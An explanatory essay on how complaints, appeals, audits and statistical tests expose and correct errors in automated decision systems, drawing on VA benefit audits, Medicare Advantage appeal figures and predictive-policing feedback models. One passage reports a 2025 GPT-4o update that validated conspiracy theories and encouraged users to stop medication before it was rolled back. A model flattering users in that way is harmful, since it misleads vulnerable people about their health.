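# What makes feedback effective at correcting automated decision systems

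## What corrective feedback is and what it has to do

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or an action, or produces a score or recommendation that largely determines the decision. Governments use these systems to assess benefit claims and visa applications, employers to sort job applicants, and banks to approve loans. Corrective feedback is the process of getting information about a wrong decision to people who can correct it. It may start with an appeal, a complaint, an audit, a warning from staff or a low rating from a user.

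### Systems, errors and signals

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes fixed rules as well as machine learning. A résumé screener that picks candidates for interview counts, and so does a tool that summarises a claimant's file for an officer, even though the officer makes the final decision. An email spam filter falls outside the definition, as does a program that applies an age limit already written into a regulation, because that program replaces nobody's judgment.

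Other regulators use narrower definitions. The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, human involvement under the Californian rules means a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The broader Canadian definition is more useful for studying errors, since a score can determine the outcome in practice even when an official signs the letter.

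Errors come in several kinds, and different evidence exposes each:

- A wrong fact: the system confuses two people with the same name and adds a stranger's wages to a claimant's income. A payslip is enough to prove the mistake.
- A wrong rule: the system treats a one-off payment as monthly income. The facts are right, and the fault shows only when someone compares the rule with the law it is supposed to apply.
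- A wrong prediction: a résumé screener gives a low score to someone who would have done the job well. No document can prove this at the time, and if the employer rejects her nobody ever finds out.
- An unlawful decision: a lender's system refuses applicants because of their ethnicity. The decision would be wrong even if every fact and forecast behind it were accurate.

A corrective signal is any information indicating that a decision or a system is wrong. For example, a claimant sends one when she mails her payslip to the benefit office to show that its decision is wrong.

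### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Suppose a benefit office's software treats a single payment of back wages as if the claimant earned that sum every month. The software refuses several hundred people who qualify, and fifty of them appeal. Officials check the payslips, reverse all fifty refusals and pay the arrears, but nobody changes the rule. The following month the software refuses another group of people with back wages, and most of them don't appeal either.

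The office has made fifty case corrections, each of which fixes one decision for one person. It has made no system correction, which would mean changing the rule, model, data or process so that the same error stops recurring. Its appeal statistics would still look excellent. An office can also fix the rule but never go back to the people it has already refused.

Legal rights to challenge automated decisions mostly concern the individual case rather than the system. Section 80 of the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers significant decisions that software takes with no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. All four safeguards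 apply to the decision about the person who complains, and none requires the organisation to change the rule that produced it. The version of Canada's directive that preceded a June 2025 amendment covers both the case and the system. Departments must offer clients whatever recourse exists against a decision, and they must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule. The recourse clause is a single sentence and does not mention the monitoring.

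Software designers sometimes let users correct a single output and help correct the system with the same action. In a design pattern for AI products, Microsoft advises developers to let users edit a faulty output and to make clear that the system will learn from the edit. Microsoft also warns that repeated correction can be more work for users than doing the task themselves.

Correcting a system also takes evidence that a single case rarely supplies. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that one bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in the system, but an accumulation of similar reports may. It notes that bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults, typically resolve each report separately. According to *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), someone who suffers a harm cannot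 know whether it is an isolated incident until it is compared with other people's experiences. In the invented office, each claimant sees one refusal, and only someone who compares the fifty files will notice the back wages in every one.

### Feedback as engineers understand it

The idea of feedback comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. O'Reilly's *Feedback Systems* describes the general principle as continuously comparing the actual output with a reference value and changing the input to counteract any deviation. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook, divides the loop into sensing, computation and actuation.

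If r is the goal and y the measured output, the gap is e = r − y. One of the most common controllers, the PID controller, calculates its adjustment u from that gap in three ways:

u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫ e dt + k_d · de/dt

The proportional term, k_p · e, responds to the current gap. The integral term adds up the gap over time, and the derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing. The proportional term pushes the output towards the goal but does not on its own bring the gap to zero. The integral term does, because a small gap that persists keeps adding to the total until the controller removes it. Officials in the benefit office who settle each appeal as it arrives and keep no tally are loosely like a controller with only a proportional term. They respond only to the present gap, so a small, steady fault can persist indefinitely.

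Corrective feedback, which engineers call negative or balancing feedback, shrinks the gap between what a system does and what it should do. Self-reinforcing feedback, which they call positive, amplifies the effects of a system's inputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of police who repeatedly return to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

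Feedback works more easily in a thermostat than in a benefit office's automated decision system. A thermostat's sensor reads the temperature whether or not anyone complains of the cold, its goal is one number, and a wire connects the sensor to the switch. A decision system often relies on refused claimants to report errors before a deadline. Its goal may be a statute that people read differently, and the supplier who can adjust the software may be in another city.

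### Seven conditions

The feedback loop can fail at any of those differences. The resulting argument has seven premises, each a condition that feedback must meet before it corrects an error.

1. The error produces a signal. People cannot complain about a system they have never heard of. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, studied 61 systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and found that in many cases press coverage first made a system's existence widely known. Where the system is visible, users may still not realise that they can correct it, a pitfall that Microsoft lists.

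2. The signal is truthful. Some people appeal against refusals that were right, and some low ratings record a user's annoyance at a correct answer. A signal can also be true of the case and misleading about the system, as when one clerk's typing mistake looks like a fault in the software.

3. The signal reaches a party able to act. The organisation that uses a system (its deployer) is often not the organisation that built it (its provider). Dai and colleagues describe a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about software for writing up appointments. The hospital can give its own staff guidelines on using the tool, but the company that develops the software needs the reports if it is to repair it.

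4. That party has authority. A programmer may know exactly which line to change and still need a minister's approval to change it. Authority over a case also differs from authority over the system. An appeals officer can have the power to reverse fifty refusals and no power to touch the rule behind them.

5. The party chooses to act. Signals can arrive in quantity on the right desk and change nothing, as with Australia's robodebt scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments, which ran for nearly four years despite reviews and press coverage.

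6. It acts in time. The correction delay runs from the first wrong decision to the moment the system stops making that error. In the third week of April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, about a week later by Dai and colleagues' account, the company had carried out a rollback, a return to the earlier version. A week is fast by the standards of public agencies, though long enough for someone to stop taking a medicine.

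7. The lesson is kept. An office can repair a rule and lose the repair when it buys new software, and another agency can make the same mistake from the beginning. Redden and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a system should first examine how similar ones have fared and account publicly for how they are addressing the earlier failures.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Because all the conditions have to hold, their success rates multiply. Take the five that lead up to a decision to act: signal, truth, arrival, authority and will. If each succeeds for 80% of errors, independently of the others, the share that gets through all five is

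0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

An organisation could accurately report that each of the five stages in its process works 80% of the time while two thirds of its errors remain uncorrected. If timeliness and memory are also required, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the share of errors corrected falls from about a third to about 21%. Correcting 80% of errors would require each of the seven conditions to hold about 97% of the time.

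One very weak step does more damage than moderate weakness in every step. If four of the five steps succeed 80% of the time, but the fifth, authority, succeeds only 10% of the time because the staff who receive complaints can seldom get the rule changed, about 4% of errors are corrected. A perfect complaints form would raise the first step to 100% and the share of errors corrected to 5%. Raising authority to 80% instead would increase that share to 33%.

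Treating the steps as independent is a large simplification. With five steps at 80%, the true share of errors corrected could be anywhere from zero to 80%. If the same fifth of errors fails at every step, the other four fifths are corrected. If each step loses a different fifth, none are. Real errors are probably closer to the first case, since an error that is easy to notice is often embarrassing to ignore. For example, Dai and colleagues observe that the fault behind the GPT-4o complaints seemed to affect all kinds of users and made for funny or inflammatory posts, while complaints about a serious flaw that affects a small group may never spread in this way. An average success rate can therefore hide a split between conspicuous errors that are nearly always fixed and obscure ones that almost never are. However the steps depend on each other, the share of errors corrected cannot exceed the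 success rate of the weakest step.

Repeated reports also raise the chance that at least one reaches the person who maintains the rule. If each of the fifty appeals had an independent 2% chance of reaching that person, the chance that at least one arrived would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Repetition helps when luck varies from one report to the next, but much less when every report faces the same obstacle, such as a supplier's contract that forbids changes.

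### Two objections

Some errors stop without any feedback about them. In April 2020 the Los Angeles Police Department stopped using PredPol, a program for forecasting where crimes would occur, which critics accused of magnifying racial bias. BuzzFeed News reported a memo in which the police chief, Michel Moore, said the decision was due to the pandemic's financial constraints and not to activists' concerns. *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that he cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Any mistakes PredPol was making in Los Angeles ended with the contract. Systems can also be stopped on principle. Redden and colleagues classed 18 of their 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, and such a ban doesn't require the system to have made a wrong decision. Their cases also include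 a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court ruled in 2020 violated human rights.

The same survey also contains evidence for the other side. Officials' or politicians' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, while procurement or ownership problems contributed to six. Authorities stopped 31 systems after putting them into use. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those cases and government review or legal challenge in 18, with some overlap. City bans followed years of campaigning, some of it informed by research showing that facial recognition misidentified women and people of colour far more often than white men. Even in Los Angeles, an inspector general had reviewed the use of predictive policing, so cost may not be the full explanation. The survey cannot show how often faulty systems are stopped, because it leaves out those that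 nobody stopped.

Another objection is that the seven conditions, though all necessary, are not enough together. Engineers have good reason to agree. FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, and Pagan and colleagues stress that negative feedback does not guarantee stability even in simple linear systems. Suppose the office's income limit is £100 too low. True complaints reach a manager with the authority and the will to respond, and she responds promptly but too strongly, moving the limit by two and a half times the gap. It is now £150 too high. Auditors then complain, and the same overreaction leaves the limit £225 too low. The error grew in each round even though all seven conditions were met.

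A defender of the argument could add an eighth condition, that the repair must be the right one and of the right size. This would answer the example, but each added condition brings the list closer to the empty claim that an error gets corrected when everything needed to correct it happens.

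## What complaints, appeals and audits reveal about a system's errors

Most corrective feedback starts with someone who has a reason to object. That person must know that an organisation made a decision about them, suspect that it is wrong, and know how to challenge it. Otherwise, even a serious error may never appear in the organisation's complaint and appeal figures.

### What people need to know before they object

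A decision letter can supply most of that knowledge. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays benefits to former soldiers and their survivors. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), federal law requires the department's decision letters to identify the issues decided, summarise the evidence and the law, list any findings in the claimant's favour and explain how to access the evidence. If the VA refuses the claim, the letter must also state which requirements the claimant did not meet.

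A widow can see from the summary of evidence in the VA's decision letter that the VA never received the hospital record she posted. She can check the list of unmet requirements to see what to send next. Findings in her favour bind later decision-makers unless they contain a clear and unmistakable error, so she should not have to prove those points again.

In WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, the disability lawyer Claire Hillan Sosa explains that leaving a required item out of a decision letter can also change a claimant's legal position. She says a refusal with a defective notice is not final, and the claim technically remains pending. The claimant can ask for a new decision with a proper notice and keep the original claim date. However, few claimants know what the law requires a letter to contain, so few will notice an omission.

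Human staff make mistakes in this area too. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that in 2024 claims processors made at least one error in about 34% of cases where they proposed or imposed a cut in disability compensation. The VA must by law notify the veteran before making such a cut. A public complaint line, such as New York City's, is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is a decision to complain about.

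### Errors in a person's favour

People have little reason to complain about being paid by mistake, and often they can't tell that it was a mistake. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, describes a family who applied for survivor benefits after a veteran died in 2023. Two days later an automated system approved payments of $22,692. The VA had accepted that the veteran's hypertension (high blood pressure) was connected to military service, but the death certificate gave the cause as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition affecting the arteries of the lungs. Connecting the two would have taken a medical opinion, and the system approved the claim without one.

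The inspector general's auditors found this payment when they reviewed automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The VA began phasing in the system in May 2020. It extracts data from scanned documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. When a claim satisfies all the rules, the system can grant it, authorise payment and write the letter without human involvement. It passes every other claim to staff.

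The system therefore never refuses anyone. Nieberg reports a concern that it may also be rejecting valid claims, but under the process the auditors describe, only staff can refuse a claim. The system's wrong decisions are mostly wrong grants, and an appeals office would hear about almost none of them.

The auditors estimated that the system made about 8,100 grants in the period. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. At least 2% of the decisions, or about 160, had legal errors that led to improper payments. These payments totaled at least $2.7 million, which works out to an average of roughly $17,000 each.

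WHQR's headline that 98% of claims were "ruined" overstates the problem, because the evidence supported most of the grants. The common faults were incomplete summaries of evidence, missing findings in the claimant's favour and badly formatted forms. They rarely changed who got paid, but they removed information that a survivor would need if the VA later tried to withdraw the benefit.

The VA's benefits administration objected that the auditors had deliberately selected extra hypertension claims, and it questioned the conclusion that such claims are more prone to error. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it had drawn no such conclusion, and that the administration's own quality staff had agreed with its error findings. Oversampling one type of claim does not distort an overall estimate if the auditors weight the results by each type's true share of all claims.

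The agency already had a quality check for automated decisions, with a separate checklist from the one for staff decisions. The checklist for automated decisions focused on whether the system had misread data, departed from its rules or decided wrongly because of a defect, not on whether anyone had gathered the right evidence or whether the overall decision was proper. A system that perfectly followed a bad rule could pass such a check every time. When the auditors examined 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

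Congress may not have known to ask about claims that the VA's system was granting without human intervention. A 2022 law required the VA to submit a modernisation plan that described how it would apply certain principles, including that automation should not be end-to-end. The auditors found that the plan did not fully explain that the system was already granting claims this way.

Auditors who sample from all decisions can find errors in both directions. The news site MeriTalk reports on another audit of VA automation, in which the inspector general examined 150 automated claims for death benefits and estimated that 83% of 12,500 claims contained an error. A related federal review, according to WHQR, found underpayment rates as high as 16% for some burial and transport benefits. Complaints might have exposed some of the underpayments, but probably none of the overpayments. (Whether automation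 explains a rise in errors in other veterans' claims is a separate dispute, which KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* describes.)

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sometimes an auditor cannot tell whether a decision was right, even after reviewing the file. Suppose a bank's software scores 10,000 loan applicants, and the bank lends to 6,000 and refuses 4,000. Three years later, 300 of the borrowers have defaulted, so the bank knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong. It doesn't know how many of its refusals were wrong, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. Anywhere from zero to 4,000 of them could have repaid.

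This is the problem of selective labels. The "label" is the true outcome, here repayment or default, and anyone checking the system sees it only for the loans the bank approved. An appeal doesn't solve the problem, because a refused borrower, like a rejected job applicant, cannot prove how she would have done. The only prediction errors the bank can observe are therefore loans it should have refused.

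Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues returned to it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Both use bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant it released comes back for trial, but never learns what a defendant it detained would have done.

The researchers used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and those people's records supply some of the missing outcomes. A bank could compare strict and lenient loan officers in the same way, but it would still learn nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

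### What successful appeals prove

Appeals leave a similar gap, since an organisation learns whether a review would change a decision only when somebody appeals. The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private-insurance version of the US public health programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers usually require prior authorisation for expensive treatment, which means they must approve it before they agree to pay.

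According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers then fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that they reconsidered. In round numbers:

- Appealed: 4,100,000 × 0.115 ≈ 471,500
- Overturned: 471,500 × 0.807 ≈ 380,500
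- Upheld: 471,500 − 380,500 ≈ 91,000
- Never appealed: 4,100,000 − 471,500 ≈ 3,628,500

Based on the appeal figures alone, the share of all denials that the insurer would overturn on appeal could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. The low figure (380,500 ÷ 4,100,000) applies if none of the unappealed denials would be overturned, and the high figure ((4,100,000 − 91,000) ÷ 4,100,000) applies if all of them would be. The figures therefore don't show that about four fifths of all the denials were wrong.

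The number could plausibly be well below 80%, because doctors know which cases are strong and may not spend an afternoon appealing a hopeless one. Many good cases may also go unappealed for reasons unrelated to their merits, since some patients are too ill to appeal and others don't know that they can.

Comparisons between services and insurers don't settle whether only the strongest cases go forward when appeals are rare. In 2022, patients and suppliers in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. These figures fit that explanation, but Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, the Medicare Advantage insurer with the lowest appeal rate in 2024 (1.6%), also had the lowest overturn rate, 51.0%.

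The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials every year. If people had been appealing only their best cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped noticeably. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many people who narrowly decided against appealing also had good cases. This may not be true of everyone who didn't appeal, and the mix of denied requests may also have changed over the five years.

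An overturned denial also doesn't necessarily show that the insurer made an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case the denial was reasonable given what the insurer had, and the fault lay in how the paperwork was collected. The published figures don't separate denials by software from denials by people, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an insurer's algorithm is wrong.

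KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. This is much lower than earlier figures but not directly comparable with them, because it covers only standard requests, not urgent ones, at the six largest insurers. KFF also weighted each insurer's rate by enrolment, because insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them.

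The choice of weighting alone can greatly change the overall overturn rate. Suppose two insurers have equal enrolment, and one overturns 900 of 1,000 appeals (90%) while the other overturns 40 of 100 (40%). Counting every appeal equally gives an overall rate of 940 ÷ 1,100, or about 85%, while weighting the insurers by enrolment gives 65%. The drop from 80.7% to 67% is therefore no evidence that insurers' decisions improved.

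Overturn rates also depend on who reviews the appeals. An insurer that rejected every appeal without reading it would report a rate of zero, however many of its denials were wrong. In 2025 the rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of this review may make Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely.

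### Checking a random sample

The way to find out about the decisions nobody appealed is to check some of them at random. Suppose independent reviewers draw 1,000 unappealed denials by lot, examine each as carefully as they would an appeal, and find that 300 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 30%. For a simple random sample of n cases with an observed rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

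1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000) ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percentage points either way. If this invented result came from the 3.6 million unappealed Medicare Advantage denials, the reversible share of all denials would be between about 33% and 38%. A thousand files would have replaced a range of 9% to 98%.

The reviewers would have to seek new evidence, as happens in an appeal, because if they read only the existing file, they would miss every case in which the doctor could have supplied a decisive document. They should also sample some approvals, because errors in people's favour occur there.

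Agencies sometimes object to the results of such samples. Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026) covers a VA audit of decisions by staff, not software. The inspector general used a random sample of 70 of the 47,300 decisions to estimate that 17,900 (about 38%) contained at least one error and that 920 had led to overpayment. The benefits administration complained that the auditors had examined only 130 decisions in all, about 0.27% of the total.

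The percentage of decisions sampled barely affects the margin of error. A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 3 points whether it comes from 47,300 decisions or from four million. A stronger complaint would have been that a sample of 70 is small, since a simple random sample of that size has a margin of about 11 points at an error rate of 38%.

The agency also said that only seven of the errors had produced improper payments, and that this was "only about 0.015 percent of all decisions reviewed." It calculated that figure by dividing the seven errors found in the 130 decisions that auditors examined by all 47,300 decisions, as if the other 47,170 contained none. Treating the 380,500 overturned Medicare Advantage denials as the full number of wrong ones would be the same mistake. The agency had better support for its statement that most of the errors were technical or procedural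 and had not affected payment.

Re-reading files does not help with selective labels, because the missing outcome isn't in the file. To learn it, the bank would have to lend to some of the people its software refuses. If it chose 200 of the 4,000 at random and 150 repaid, it could estimate that 75% of those it refused would have repaid, give or take 6 points, but it would also have 50 bad loans. Whether refusing the whole group was a mistake would then depend on the interest the bank could charge. A court or a hospital may be unable to justify such an experiment.

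Random samples are poor at finding faults that affect few people. If a group makes up 1% of claimants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of its members. Even if the system decided all ten cases wrongly, the overall error rate would rise by at most one percentage point, and auditors who had no reason to look at that group could easily miss the problem. People in the group are more likely to notice that something is wrong, so their reports are worth collecting.

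### When single reports become evidence of a pattern

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* sets out a statistical test for reports of harm. After each new report, the test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system.

Let μ⁰ be the group's share of the population, μ its underlying share of the reports, and β a factor greater than 1 that the administrator chooses. The null hypothesis is that the group is not overrepresented by that factor:

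μ < β · μ⁰

The alternative hypothesis is that μ > β · μ⁰. In the invented benefit office whose software misread back wages, if people with back wages are 10% of claimants and β is 1.5, the null hypothesis is that they account for less than 15% of reports in the long run.

In the simplest version, the test statistic is the number of reports from the group so far. The test flags the group when that number reaches the threshold

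θ = t · β · μ⁰ + C · √(2.07 · t · ln(k(2 + log₂ t)²/α))

where t is the number of reports received, k is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging a group wrongly. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group right at the boundary. The second is an allowance for luck. It has to be generous because the administrator checks many groups and checks them again after every report. With an ordinary significance test, somebody who kept looking would eventually get a false alarm by chance.

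With 20 groups, α at 10% and C at ½, the office would flag people with back wages if they filed 38 of the first 100 reports. The threshold would be 223 of the first 1,000 reports and 1,736 of the first 10,000. The required share falls from 38% to about 17% as reports accumulate, approaching 15%.

A flag shows that a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population. To conclude that the system harms the group more often, the administrator needs an assumption about who reports. The report-to-incidence ratio is the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm. If no group's ratio is more than b times the population's, a flagged group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) is at least β/b.

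This follows because a group can be overrepresented only if it suffers more harm or files more reports for the same harm. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If b is actually 2, that lower bound falls to 0.875, and the group could be suffering less harm than average.

The researchers first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. The researchers replayed the reports in order of arrival for 29 groups defined by age and sex, with β set to 2. Depending on the version used, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 28 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators authorised the vaccine for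 ages 12 to 15. Published studies did not confirm the pattern in young men until later.

This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and selected reports that mentioned it. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted the same choice at the time.

The mortgage trial, which was harder, used 2019 applications to three of the largest US lenders and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt for their income. No database of complaints existed, so the researchers simulated one in three ways. In the first, everyone who was refused sent a report. In the second, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, and in the third they were less likely to.

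Because the researchers had the full data, they could check each alarm against the true rates. In all but one of the combinations that produced an alarm, the first group flagged had an average relative risk between about 1.5 and 2. This measure counts refusals of financially healthy applicants as a share of the whole group, so a group with many such applicants could score highly even if lenders treated them the same as similar applicants in other groups.

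### Speed against false alarms

The researchers compared three versions of the test. The finite-sample version uses the threshold above with C set to ½, and its limit on false alarms holds for any number of reports. The asymptotic version uses a smaller C, which in the benefit-office example would lower the requirement from 38 of the first 100 reports to 31. Its limit strictly holds only as the number of reports becomes very large.

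The betting version gives each group one unit of imaginary money and, at every report, bets part of it against the null hypothesis. The money grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it comes from someone else. If the null hypothesis is true, the money is not expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 units is at most 1 in 200. If a group is flagged when its money reaches 200 units, the total chance of a false alarm across 20 groups is at most 10%.

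The table shows how many reports each version needed before its first alarm. The mortgage figures are averages over 100 random orderings of the reports, with one report from each person who was refused a loan.

| Version of the test | Vaccine data, β = 2 | Mortgage data, β = 1.2 | Mortgage data, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 34 | 69 | 2,703 |
| Betting | 61 | 519 | 9,977 |
| Finite-sample | 69 | 1,546 | 29,751 (no alarm in 24 of 100 runs) |

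The asymptotic version was always the fastest, but in one setting its speed led it to flag groups with little excess risk. With β at 1.6 and financially weaker applicants the most likely to report, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. In the same setting, the betting version took 1,688 reports and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71.

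An overly cautious test can also miss real harm. When β was 1.8 and financially healthier applicants were the most likely to report, the finite-sample version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of its 100 runs. The betting version raised an alarm in 99 runs, for groups that suffered the harm almost twice as often as average.

The right balance between speed and stronger evidence depends on what follows an alarm. If a clerk will read fifty files, a false alarm wastes a day or two, so the fast version makes sense. If the alarm will suspend a system that pays people's rent, it is worth waiting for better evidence. An administrator can also start with a low β and raise it as reports come in, which the researchers show is statistically valid.

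### A standing system for reports, and the people who don't use it

Dai and colleagues propose making this kind of analysis a permanent institution, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and would decide in advance which kinds of findings should lead to action. The administrator could be the system's provider, its deployer, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

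Dai and colleagues contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics who analysed them together found worrying trends. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is monitored for side effects that appear unusually often, and this has uncovered several. The comparison suggests that looking for patterns across reports is useful, but the two databases differ in many other ways. For example, doctors and manufacturers are legally required to report some events to VAERS.

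The test can be wrong because some groups complain more than others. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, suffers no more harm than anyone else and is twice as likely to report it. It will file 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%, of the reports, so with β at 1.5 the test will eventually flag it. Suppose another group of the same size suffers twice the average harm of everyone else but is half as likely to report it. It will file 10% of the reports, the same as its share of the population, and the test will probably never flag it.

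Testing at β = 1.8 for a relative risk of 1.2 assumes that no group's report-to-incidence ratio exceeds 1.5 times the average. That assumption failed in the mortgage data, where one group's ratio was 2.3 times the average even when everyone who was refused a loan sent a report, because many of the group's reports came from people whose finances were not healthy.

Dai and colleagues accept that reports can be biased, noisy or deliberately misleading, and that some people will never send one. They argue that these problems call for careful design of a reporting system rather than doing without one. Administrators can assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary, or verify a subset of the reports. Other researchers have developed methods for estimating and correcting differences in reporting rates. Dai and colleagues argue that only a working system can show how people would actually behave.

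When a group reports too much, checking a few dozen of its reports would soon reveal that the harm was ordinary. This works less well for groups that report too little, because there may be no reports to check. For them, an organisation has to go back to random sampling, this time within each group. A sample of 400 decisions per group would give each group's error rate to within about 5 percentage points, even if nobody in the group had ever complained.

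## Feedback that makes a system worse

Random sampling gives reliable evidence because the auditor chooses which decisions to examine. Organisations often rely instead on signals that no auditor selected, such as crime records or users' ratings. These signals can be abundant and cheap to collect but misleading, and an organisation that acts on misleading signals will make its system worse.

### Truthful signals and plentiful ones

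A feedback signal is reliable if it rises when the system makes more of the errors the signal is used to measure, and falls when the system makes fewer. It doesn't have to capture every error. If one in ten wronged claimants complains, and that share stays steady, complaints will double when errors double.

A large amount of feedback can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a benefit office's chatbot answers 20% of questions wrongly, and users who cannot check the answers rate its manners instead. Five per cent of ratings are thumbs-down. The office makes the chatbot friendlier, and the thumbs-down rate drops to 2%, while 20% of the answers are still wrong. Collecting more ratings would only measure manners more precisely. A thousand ratings would measure the original 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a million would measure it to within about 0.04.

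### When a system produces its own evidence

Imagine a city with two districts, east and west, that have the same amount of crime. Police records start at 11 crimes in the east and 10 in the west. Every day, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with the higher count, where the officers record one crime. Nobody records crime in the other district.

| Day | East | West | East's share of records |
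|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 365 | 376 | 10 | 97% |

Each recorded crime really happened, but the comparison between the districts is false. A difference of one crime, which could easily be due to chance, has permanently determined where the police go. The table would look the same if the west had twice as much crime as the east, because no patrol would go to the west to find it.

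Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less rigid rule, under which chance decides where the patrol goes and the recorded counts set the odds. They represented the records as an urn of coloured balls. In this example it would hold 11 red balls for the east and 10 black balls for the west, and each day would have three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the patrol to the district of that colour.
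2. Put the ball back.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 11 and 10, the final share averages 52%, and about a third of the time it will be below 42% or above 63%. The police could run this system for decades without learning that the districts have equal crime.

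With unequal crime, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit has an 11% chance of finding a crime in the east and a 10% chance in the west. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the east about 52% of them. In their model the east ends up with all of them. The chance that the next new ball is red is

n_E · λ_E / (n_E · λ_E + n_W · λ_W)

where n is the number of balls for each district and λ is the chance that a visit finds a crime. Because λ_E is slightly larger, the east's share of new balls always exceeds its share of the existing ones, and its lead keeps growing.

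Crimes that residents report by phone don't depend on where the patrol went, so they weaken this effect, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, to calculate that 56.7% of patrols should go to the one with more drug crime. When their model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent 100% there. With officers' and residents' reports weighted equally, their equation gives about 60%.

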